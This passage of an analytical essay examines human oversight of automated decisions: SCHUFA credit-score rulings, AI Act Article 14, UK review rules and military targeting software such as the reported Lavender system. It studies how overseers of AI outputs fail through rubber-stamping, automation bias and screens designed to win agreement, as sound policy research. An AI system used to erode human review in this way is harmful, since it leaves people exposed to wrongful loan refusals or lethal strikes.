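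Other German courts disagree about who has to prove the score's influence. *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment of the regional court LG Bayreuth, concerned a woman whom several banks had refused consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. She had to show that each bank had turned down a specific application. The court presumed that a lender who pays for a score relies on it, and left SCHUFA to prove otherwise. It thought a lender handling many small loans would very rarely recheck a refusal after a bad score, while for large loans the score might be only one consideration. SCHUFA offered no evidence of how its customers decided, and the court awarded the woman €3,000.

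The higher regional court in Munich (OLG München) took a narrower view in *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025), a notice that it intended to dismiss a similar claim. It asked whether the person deciding still has a choice, or whether anything besides the score can influence the result. The claimant had to prove that the score was decisive, and he had not identified any contract he had lost because of it. The judges also noted that SCHUFA passes on records of missed payments along with the score. The claimant had such records, and they alone might lead a bank to refuse him.

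That last point shows a limit of the test. A bank that ignores the score and relies on SCHUFA's payment records has more discretion and may escape Article 22, but it still depends on SCHUFA for information about the applicant.

The Munich judges doubted that scores usually determine loans, because German law requires lenders to consider other facts, such as income and assets. This requirement does not show how much those facts affect the result, and PayTechLaw notes that neither the EU's consumer credit directive nor the German law implementing it settles how much weight they must have. The judges also suggested that SCHUFA could avoid the prohibition by requiring its customers, in their contracts, to consider other factors. SCHUFA told the Bayreuth court that it already prohibited its customers from processing scores automatically. A lender can easily satisfy such a clause by having an officer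 approve every result.

PayTechLaw reports that regional courts in Bamberg and Leipzig also ruled against SCHUFA, which said it would appeal, and that the higher court in Nuremberg agreed with the one in Munich. The higher courts are right that the CJEU did not presume that every score is decisive. But the Bayreuth approach puts the burden on SCHUFA, which is better placed to meet it because it can ask its customers how they use its scores, something a rejected applicant often cannot find out.

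Austria's highest administrative court has taken a position closer to Munich's. In the case it decided on 11 June 2026, a mail-order company had obtained a customer's credit score in 2019. A lower court had found that a bad score could automatically prevent a customer from paying by invoice or in instalments, and held that the credit agency owed this customer an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling because the lower court had not identified an actual decision about him. It required a specific decision that the score had decisively shaped, and held that the possibility of a score influencing someone was not enough.

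This rule limits Article 22 to cases of real harm. But an applicant is entitled to the explanation only if the score led to her being refused the contract, and she may want the explanation to find out whether it did.

### What the supplier has to explain

The CJEU set the standard for these explanations on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person affected can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An agency that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

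The judges in Bayreuth made this precise by ordering SCHUFA to state, for each piece of data it had used, what the woman's score would have been without it. But removing one item at a time can be misleading. If either of two late-payment records is enough to lower someone's score, removing just one changes nothing, so both look harmless. The court therefore ordered SCHUFA to group similar items in such cases and state the score without the whole group.

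The Wiesbaden court allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula secret, but required it to rank the factors by their influence on OQ's score and explain how changes to those factors would alter the score. Applicants can use this information to find errors, but they receive it after the refusal, and the order does not require SCHUFA to give it to the loan officer beforehand.

SCHUFA changed its scoring method on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. PPC Land had earlier reported that the planned system would replace more than 250 possible factors with 12 criteria with published points, so that consumers could work out their own scores. In the courtroom model's terms, this brings the score closer to a known signal. A bank can now better understand what the score measures, but may rely on it as heavily as before.

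### Proposals to change the law

Germany could make scoring lawful by authorising it with suitable safeguards. Section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act already regulates the use of scores but does not expressly cover their calculation. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 was sufficient. The Bayreuth court held that it was not, while the Munich judges thought that calculating a score could count as using it.

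A bill before the Bundestag in 2024 would have replaced section 31 with a new section 37a, partly in response to the judgment, but parliament did not vote on it before the legislative term ended. The government later revived the idea. In February 2026 Bitkom (2026), a trade association for the digital industry, objected that the new draft completely banned using address and bank account data, which it said would hamper fraud prevention. A law of this kind would limit what goes into the score and protect the people scored, but banks could still let the score determine their decisions.

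The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal set out when automated decisions are allowed, and specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise in the Council that appeared to drop the change.

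Even the Commission's version might not have helped SCHUFA much. The Bayreuth court rejected the contract exception because the woman had applied to banks and had no contract with SCHUFA. If other courts agree, a wider exception would mainly benefit lenders that automate their own decisions, and an agency that supplies a decisive score would still need a law that permits this or the applicant's consent.

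## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight and the British test of an independent reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the SCHUFA judgment applied, restricts decisions that no human really makes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what a human overseer of a "high-risk" AI system must be able to do. These systems include many of those that recruit staff, score borrowers or help officials examine asylum claims. Companies must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

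The duty does not apply yet because a July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk rules. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, must comply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. The original date was 2 August 2026. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028.

### What the overseer must be able to do

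The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that a high-risk AI system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | What this tells her about the case |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Nothing directly, but she learns how the system tends to perform |
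| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing; it is a warning about her own judgment |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Only what the output already contains |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Nothing; it is a decision right |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Nothing; it is a decision right |

None of the five expressly gives her information about the case from outside the system. The most useful is (a), which brings her closer to having a known signal. Suppose an EU country used a summarising tool like the British one, and officials knew that 9% of its summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. An official would expect about nine bad summaries in every hundred, but she would need the transcripts to find out which ones they were.

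A regulator could read (a) more strictly, as requiring access to the source. An overseer who must detect anomalies arguably needs that access, because nobody can detect an omitted arrest from a summary that omits it. But Article 14 does not state this requirement, and a company could reply that such access was not "appropriate and proportionate".

The warning about automation bias applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The drafters therefore recognised that an overseer can have the final say and still defer too much. But the Act requires only that she be able to remain aware of this tendency. A general warning, like the investors' knowledge of the bank's bonus, does not show her which outputs to doubt.

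Point (d) gives the overseer a full veto over each output, since she can use it "in any particular situation". The veto's value depends on how good her reasons are for using it. The stop button in (e) suits a machine that could injure someone as it runs, but it would be of little use to a loan officer reading a score.

Article 14 also leaves much of the design of oversight to the system's supplier, which must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for its customer to implement. A supplier could therefore comply with every item on the list without giving the overseer any information that is independent of the system. The customer can still add its own checks. Other articles require suppliers to meet standards for data and accuracy, and Article 14 presents oversight partly as protection against the risks that remain despite these requirements.

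### Two people checking a face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" brings this rule closer to informational independence than anything else in the article. However, recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Article 14 also doesn't specify what they must compare the match with, so both may look at the same two photographs and make the same mistake.

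Suppose the system produces 1,000 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 4%, or 40 people. Suppose instead that half of the false matches are close lookalikes, and that each checker confirms 40% of the lookalikes and none of the others. Each checker still confirms 200 people, but both confirm 16% of the 500 lookalikes, or 80 people. The second checker then catches 120 of the first one's mistakes, compared with 160 in the first calculation.

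A second checker could catch more false matches by using a different source of information than by reviewing the same photographs. If the first checker looked at the photographs and the second asked for an identity document, which exposed nine in ten of the remaining false matches, only 20 people would still be wrongly matched.

The rule protects people only against false matches. When the system misses someone on the watchlist, it produces no match for the checkers to verify. The EU or a member state can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities by law if it considers the two-person check disproportionate, although a false match by these authorities could lead to an arrest or deportation.

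### Human review on request in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it. A briefing by the law firm Dechert, *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), explains that organisations may now use automated decisions more widely, including decisions without human involvement. The main exception is for special category data, such as information about someone's health or ethnic origin.

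In return, an organisation must provide safeguards. While Parliament was still debating the law, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* described the main ones as rights to make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision. The organisation must also tell people about its automated decisions.

*Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review in this system helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also one of the safeguards that apply if it does. Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. An employer who passed off a rubber stamp as meaningful involvement would therefore deny a rejected applicant both a real human decision and the right to ask for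 one.

The British relaxation could make companies less tempted to appoint reviewers who do very little. Under the EU's rule, a company may need a human reviewer for its decision to be lawful, which gives it a strong reason to appoint one of this kind. A British company can often automate decisions openly and keep its reviewers for people who object. Those reviewers would have fewer cases and more time for each, but people who did not object would get no review.

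The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has tried to define meaningful involvement in draft guidance that was open for consultation until May 2026. It also collected evidence from more than 30 employers, many of whom thought their AI tools only supported human decisions. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports that the ICO rejects this view when a manager reviews only the candidates on an automated shortlist and lacks the time, information or authority to override it. A reviewer needs the authority, information and genuine capacity to change the outcome before it takes effect.

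Even a careful reviewer may lack information when a system makes the shortlist. Suppose a system picks 50 of 500 applicants for a manager, who reads all 50 applications in full and rejects any recommendation she dislikes. She has good independent information about these 50 people, but she never sees the other 450 applications, so she cannot overrule the system's decision to reject them.

She could discover a serious problem without reading all 450 rejected applications. If 45 of them deserved an interview, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of those 45 about 88% of the time. She would then have reason to doubt the shortlist, but she would have to read more applications to find the rest.

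Tech Times also reports that the ICO's draft guidance points towards tools that show explanations and uncertainty estimates and can be overridden. The explanations and estimates may help a manager decide which recommendations to question, but they come from the same system as the recommendations.

### A reviewer with a view of her own

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of the British Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The report followed an inquiry that took more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence. On automated decisions, it says that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful human involvement or intervention.

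Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes this passage in *Human rights in the loop* and explains the standard behind it, which is that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) similarly reports that a human in the loop should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the outcome properly.

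This standard comes closer to informational independence than Article 14 does, because it covers how the reviewer forms her view as well as whether she can understand and reject the output. But a reviewer can be independent in one sense and not in another. An official might be under no pressure from her managers and still know a claimant only through an AI summary. Another might read the whole transcript but fear for her job if she disagrees with the system. The committee's standard makes most sense if neither official counts as independent.

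The word "simply" allows the system some influence, and courts would have to decide how much is too much, as they have with SCHUFA's scores. The official could meet the standard by reading the source and writing down a provisional view before she sees the AI system's output. The organisation could then count how often she changed her mind and check whether the changes were improvements. Her view would still not be fully independent if the system had chosen which documents were in the file.

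Reading the source first would also remove most of the time saving. Doing so only for a random sample would preserve more of it. If officials in the Home Office's asylum pilot had reviewed one claim in five without the summary, the average saving would have fallen from 23 minutes per transcript to about 18. They could then have compared the summaries with what they had read to see how often the tool left out something important. However, this would not have given them their own view of the other four-fifths of cases.

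The committee recommended a dedicated AI Bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. It also criticised how freely large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find the risks. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

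The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, in *AI & Human Rights*). The deadline passed "with no commitments", according to the campaign group Privacy International's page *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Overseers who cannot correct the system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that better wording would solve the problem. His 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies. As Crick summarises it, these policies often assume that people can perform oversight tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. The policies may also falsely reassure people about flawed or controversial systems.

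On this argument, a promise of oversight can do harm even if the overseer corrects some mistakes. For example, an agency might want to use an algorithm that critics say makes too many errors. The agency replies that an official will check every result, and this makes the algorithm acceptable. If the official usually cannot recognise the errors, most of them remain, and the agency and the supplier can blame her for missing them.

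Suppose officials working alone get 6% of cases wrong, while an algorithm gets 10% wrong. An agency adopts the algorithm anyway and promises human oversight. The overseers catch one error in five and add none of their own, so 8% of decisions are wrong. They have improved on the algorithm's results, but the public is worse off than when officials decided alone. Without the promise of oversight, the agency might not have adopted the algorithm.

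The example holds only if the promise changes the agency's decision. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the overseers reduce errors from 10% to 8%. Green's objection is therefore strongest against controversial systems that could not win approval without a human check.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The justification would then go through democratic public review, and the agency could proceed only with approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas a reviewer who doubts a single output usually has to find the error herself.

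The public would still depend on the agency to select the evidence they judged. An outside body that ran its own tests would reduce this dependence. The committee's proposal for prior approval and an independent oversight body is a step towards this, although Ludlam and colleagues warn that a single regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge. The tests would also need repeating as the system and its users changed.

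An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, supports Green's doubts about overseers. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Outside an experiment, people might be more careful because real jobs and loans depend on their decisions, or less careful after months of routine.

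Discrimination is especially hard to see one case at a time. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 qualified men and only 45 of 100 equally qualified women. Each rejected candidate, man or woman, may have some weakness that makes the rejection look reasonable. An overseer who reads ten files could easily miss the difference, but she would see it at once in the totals. Her veto applies to individual outputs, but the evidence of unfairness is in the totals, so someone has to collect them and show them to her or to a person who can change the system.

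### Conditions for oversight that works

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight by its results. Oversight is "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The paper does not offer a legal interpretation, but its standard is more demanding than Article 14's list of five abilities, because an overseer could have all five without improving decisions or outcomes.

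Much of the paper is about organisations' wrong assumptions, such as that a system will hand difficult cases to a human. A system may fail to detect that a case is difficult. The EDPS wants a welfare system to alert an official when someone's income records conflict with her declared income, and to transfer the case if necessary. This would direct human attention to where it is most useful. But the system would still determine which cases the official examined, and it would miss any conflict it had not been built to detect.

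The EDPS also recommends that systems give confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision. Zheng and colleagues are less optimistic about such aids. If a system has misread a document, its rationale may repeat the misreading, and its confidence score may still be high.

Effective oversight also requires authority. Operators may follow a system they distrust because they fear being blamed if they override it and it turns out to be right. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

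Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the decisions are automated and to apply effective oversight. For example, police in Durham introduced a tool in 2017 to assess the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions, but the EDPS says they frequently followed the tool. That alone does not prove they relied on it too much, because they might have reached the same view without it. The presumption is still useful because the organisation can investigate whether officers relied on the tool too much more easily than a suspect can.

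### What a named human still provides

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this criticism. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, describes human oversight as an important but unreliable safeguard and argues that its quality depends heavily on relationships among the people around the system. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues on the jobs a human can do in an automated process, which include correcting errors, slowing the process down, justifying its results and taking responsibility for them. Someone who is bad at correcting errors may still be worth having for the other jobs.

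An overseer who sees only an AI's output can still veto obvious errors. The EDPS says that Babylon Health's symptom checker, which served patients of Britain's National Health Service, advised that a woman with a breast lump might be experiencing "hysteria". A doctor reading this would reject it immediately. But the EDPS says the checker also failed to detect heart attacks, and a doctor who saw only reassuring advice, without the patient's symptoms, would have no reason to object. A veto therefore protects people mainly against mistakes that are visible in the output.

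Naming a person also makes it harder to blame the computer. A court, manager or journalist can ask her why she approved a decision, which gives her a reason to look more closely. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, a larger personal stake raises the value of being informed. This works only if she can obtain the information. Otherwise, holding her responsible protects the supplier and her employer more than the public, which is part of Green's complaint.

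The best argument for keeping a human involved is the right of appeal, because it can bring in information that the system never had. A driver who loses access to a ride-hailing app may know that a suspicious trip had an innocent explanation. A human reviewer who heard that explanation would have information that the company's software had not created or filtered. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed the fine.

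Similarly, teachers and students could compare the algorithm's grades for the English exams with the teachers' predictions. After widespread protests, the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days. The advisory group had been unable to stop the grades from being used beforehand.

People can appeal only if they know there is something to contest. The Ofqual errors were easy to notice because thousands of students had predicted grades. A rejected job applicant may not know that software screened her application. To address this, the committee recommends an obligation to disclose when an AI system that significantly affects people is in use and to explain fully what it is being used for, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Such a notice would also help the reviewer, because the applicant may be the only person able to tell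 the reviewer what the system got wrong.

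## Officers approving targets proposed by software

People whom an army has marked for attack get no notice and cannot appeal, unlike a rejected job applicant, who can sometimes tell a reviewer what the software got wrong. Someone on the attacking side therefore has to find any mistake before the strike. When software proposes the targets, that task often falls to the officer who approves them.

### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

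*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) gives the Israeli HARPY as an example of an autonomous weapon. Its crew programs it before launch to circle over an area and destroy any radar it detects. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out in 2021 that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target.

A decision-support system combines intelligence, such as phone records and drone footage, and proposes people or buildings as targets. An officer approves or refuses each proposal, and a pilot or gun crew carries out the attack. The officer knows what the target is but may have no idea whether the software was right to propose it.

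Diplomats in Geneva have been drafting rules only for autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a working draft by a United Nations group of government experts, covers systems that find, choose and attack targets "without intervention by a human operator". An officer's approval is an intervention, so the definition leaves out software that only proposes targets, even if the officer approves every proposal.

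Suppose an army wants to kill everyone whose phone records fit a certain pattern. If it gives the pattern to an armed drone that searches for matches, the draft applies, because setting a target's parameters in advance does not count as intervening. Under the draft, the army should then limit the drone's area, its operating time and the number of attacks it can make on its own. If software uses the same pattern to list names and an officer signs the list, these limits do not apply. Under the draft, states should also reduce automation bias, but only with autonomous weapons, even though an officer who reads software's proposals all day is especially exposed to it.

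Stricter rules for autonomous weapons would not close this gap. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a civilian bus that carried soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time of the strike. Neither proposal would apply to the officer's signed list of names.

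### The reports about Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes a decision-support system that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The investigation relies on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by an initial. Outsiders cannot check what the officers saw, and the army disputes much of what they said.

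According to the officers, Lavender looked for members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. +972 Magazine reports that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. According to The Conversation's summary of the investigation, a second system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked these people and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families.

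The officers said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval for them to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why the software had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one officer said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". He normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was male. The check made some sense because the armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

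Abraham also reports that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. This figure came from a manual check of several hundred people on its lists, before the army approved the lists for general use. The people Lavender wrongly marked reportedly included police officers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had his old phone. Most of these people could be men, in which case checking a target's sex would not reveal the mistake.

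Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only the target's sex would remove the 20 women and approve the other 980 people. Of these, 80 would still be mistakes, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to 8.2%.

In a statement to the *Guardian*, the army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. The army said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

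Both sides therefore accept that the software existed and that intelligence staff used it. The reported review time, error rate and sweeping approval all rest on the unnamed officers' testimony. That testimony deserves some weight because it describes their own work and goes against the interests of the army they served in, but six people may not represent everyone who used the system. Part of their account is also compatible with the army's statement, which mainly describes what the rules require. Staff under pressure may not have followed those rules.

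Wide press coverage adds little confirmation, because several newspapers can carry the story while relying on the same six officers. Fortune (2024) based its report on the +972 investigation and noted that +972 had also shared the officers' accounts with the *Guardian*.

### What a 10% error rate means for the officer

If the officers' account is accurate, they had the right to decide but little information independent of the software. Unlike proposals in Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the software's proposals can do great harm when they are wrong, because a strike on the wrong person is far worse than no strike. If nine in ten proposals are correct, an officer who cannot check any of them should refuse them all if he considers one wrongful killing more than nine times as bad as one correct strike is useful.

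International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An officer who could examine the raw intelligence in a doubtful case therefore cannot legally rely on the software's average error rate alone, even if the software is right nine times in ten.

Checking would have taken a lot of work, but it would have been possible. If all 37,000 people had come up for approval, one officer spending 20 seconds on each would have finished in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the work would have taken about 12,300 hours, or roughly a month of eight-hour days for 50 officers. Even 20 minutes might not be enough to judge a difficult case, and a longer review would delay strikes, which matters when a target is about to move.

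### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent sources confirm that armies use decision-support software, but give fewer details about how officers review its proposals. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, describes such systems as fully integrated into current armed conflicts, where armies use them to plan attacks, select targets and assess the results. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) cites a 2025 US Air Force exercise that paired people with AI systems in an "accelerated kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Air Force said it wanted to measure how the machine could support human decision-makers without replacing them. Neither source establishes how carefully an officer checked any particular target.

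The evidence on fully autonomous attacks is more disputed. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed that fully autonomous weapons had been used to target humans directly, although an ICRC official said that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield. In November, activists claimed that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used to some extent in conflict zones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). If the experts are right, people still formally approve attacks on other people, which makes the quality of that approval more important.

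### The American directive and the Geneva talks

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must generally review new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are mostly exempt from this review, even if software suggested the targets.

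A program that only sorts intelligence may not count as a weapon system. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds a regulatory gap in the use of AI for target development, which means finding and documenting targets before anyone approves an attack. He also objects to the popular demand for a "human in the loop", because the phrase sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement and ignores the people who shape the decision earlier. He wants the Department of Defense to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, and argues that its existing rules already apply this standard in a disjointed way.

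In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC says that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine for themselves whether it is lawful. It accepts that they may use AI tools to do so, and thinks that well-designed tools could reduce harm to civilians. A system might, for example, give an officer a reason to refuse a target by warning him that the building is now a hospital, whereas Lavender reportedly gave officers mainly reasons to approve.

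The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week. Austria's delegate complained there that a few countries had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia's delegate supported human control but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

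At the review conference in November 2026, countries agreed to two more years of talks to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on such an agreement. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

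Even a binding treaty would not cover targeting approved by an officer if it kept the definition in the 2025 draft. Negotiators could widen the definition, but a single country could block the change.

### Is an approval based only on the system's file control?

Critics of AI targeting think an officer's approval is worth little if the software supplies the whole case for the attack. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. Moyes, whom Wood credits with the phrase "meaningful human control", now wants those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a statistical score cannot replace the judgments about quality and context that the law requires, such as how much harm to civilians is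 excessive. It fears that states will gradually accept the score as a legal assessment.

Others reply that target files were never complete, and that if relying on someone else's summary rules out control, few senior commanders have ever had it. An officer who approved a strike 30 years ago usually relied on a file that analysts had compiled, and had not listened to the intercepted calls. The analysts chose what to include, and they also made mistakes and had careers to protect.

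This reply is right about the past, but software increases the number of files as well as changing who writes them. An officer who receives three files a day can question the analysts, ask for another source and wait for the answer. With hundreds of files, he has no time to do this, which is the overload that Aghion and Tirole identified. An army can test the software on old cases, but only if it knows the right answers from other evidence. If it counts everyone killed in a strike as a militant because the software marked him as one, the measured error rate will be zero.

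Davidovic looks for human judgment in earlier decisions, such as how to test a weapon and where to use it. Aegis, an American ship-defence system, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Its commander chooses in advance how independently it may respond to different kinds of threat, and may require human approval for some of them. The commander has to make the important choice beforehand because a missile can arrive too quickly for an officer to study information about it.

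Davidovic also doubts that approving targets one at a time is morally special. Suppose one officer targets a man because he is wearing an enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a friendly base, and another sets up a defensive system to attack anyone who meets the same description. Davidovic sees no moral difference between the officers if the information is equally good, so she would add human approval only where tests showed that it improved the results.

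Her argument depends on the rule working as well in use as it did when the officer wrote it. A person approving each target might notice that a man was surrendering or wounded, which the written description did not cover. The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons against people partly for this reason. But an officer reading a file with no information about surrender would not notice it either, so individual approval helps only if he has information the system lacks.

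### Designing the screen so that the officer agrees

Davidovic also explains how testing can weaken later approval. Developers test a targeting system together with its operators. When the operators wrongly reject good proposals, the developers change the training or the screen display until the results improve.

She imagines a system that recognises military targets better than people do. During tests, staff distrust it whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove the distracting object from the display, and the staff then accept the system's proposals, which are correct. Accuracy improves and nobody intends to deceive anyone, but the staff can no longer see the detail that made them hesitate.

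If the army later uses the system in a town with real school buses, that detail could be the only visible warning. The operator could still refuse, but the developers would have removed his reason to do so. As with the prosecutor's investigation, the decider constantly agrees partly because of the design. Davidovic concludes that requiring human approval can create an illusion of control and distract from better safeguards, including not using AI for some tasks.

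People can therefore control targeting through the design of the process, but they are often not the people who approve each target. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the commanders made the important decision when they let staff adopt its lists without checking the intelligence. They reportedly knew the error rate, and they could have demanded longer reviews or limited the system to senior militants. On this account, humans did control the targeting, but the junior officers who approved targets were mainly carrying out a policy their superiors had already chosen. It would be unfair to hold only those junior officers responsible for the results.

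This also exposes a weakness in the case for control by design. Commanders can fully control a targeting system and still choose rules that kill many innocent people. Supporters of this approach need to say which limits commanders must set and who will check them. The Geneva draft partly does this for autonomous weapons by limiting area, duration and the number of attacks. An army could apply the same limits to targets that software proposes and an officer approves.

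### How to recognise a real review

Refusal rates are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can mislead. The table compares five imaginary officers, each of whom reviews 1,000 files.

| How the officer reviews | Wrong files among the 1,000 | Files he refuses | Wrong files he refuses | Share of errors he catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses 20 files at random | 100 | 20 | 2 | 2% |
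| Checks only that the target is male | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Compares each file with separate intelligence | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70% |
| Does the same with a more accurate system | 10 | 7 | 7 | 70% |

The last officer refuses fewer files than the one who refuses at random, but reviews them much better. A refusal rate near zero is therefore worrying only if the system makes mistakes more often than officers refuse its files. A falling refusal rate is just as ambiguous, because developers who study past refusals may have made the system more accurate or may only have made its files more convincing.

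The share of errors an officer catches is better evidence, and an army could measure it in training by mixing in files it knows are wrong. An officer who approved 50 out of 50 such files would very probably catch fewer than 6% of similar errors in real work. The planted files would need realistic mistakes, such as a phone that now belongs to someone else. If most of the files simply named women, an officer who checked only the target's sex would do well on the test.

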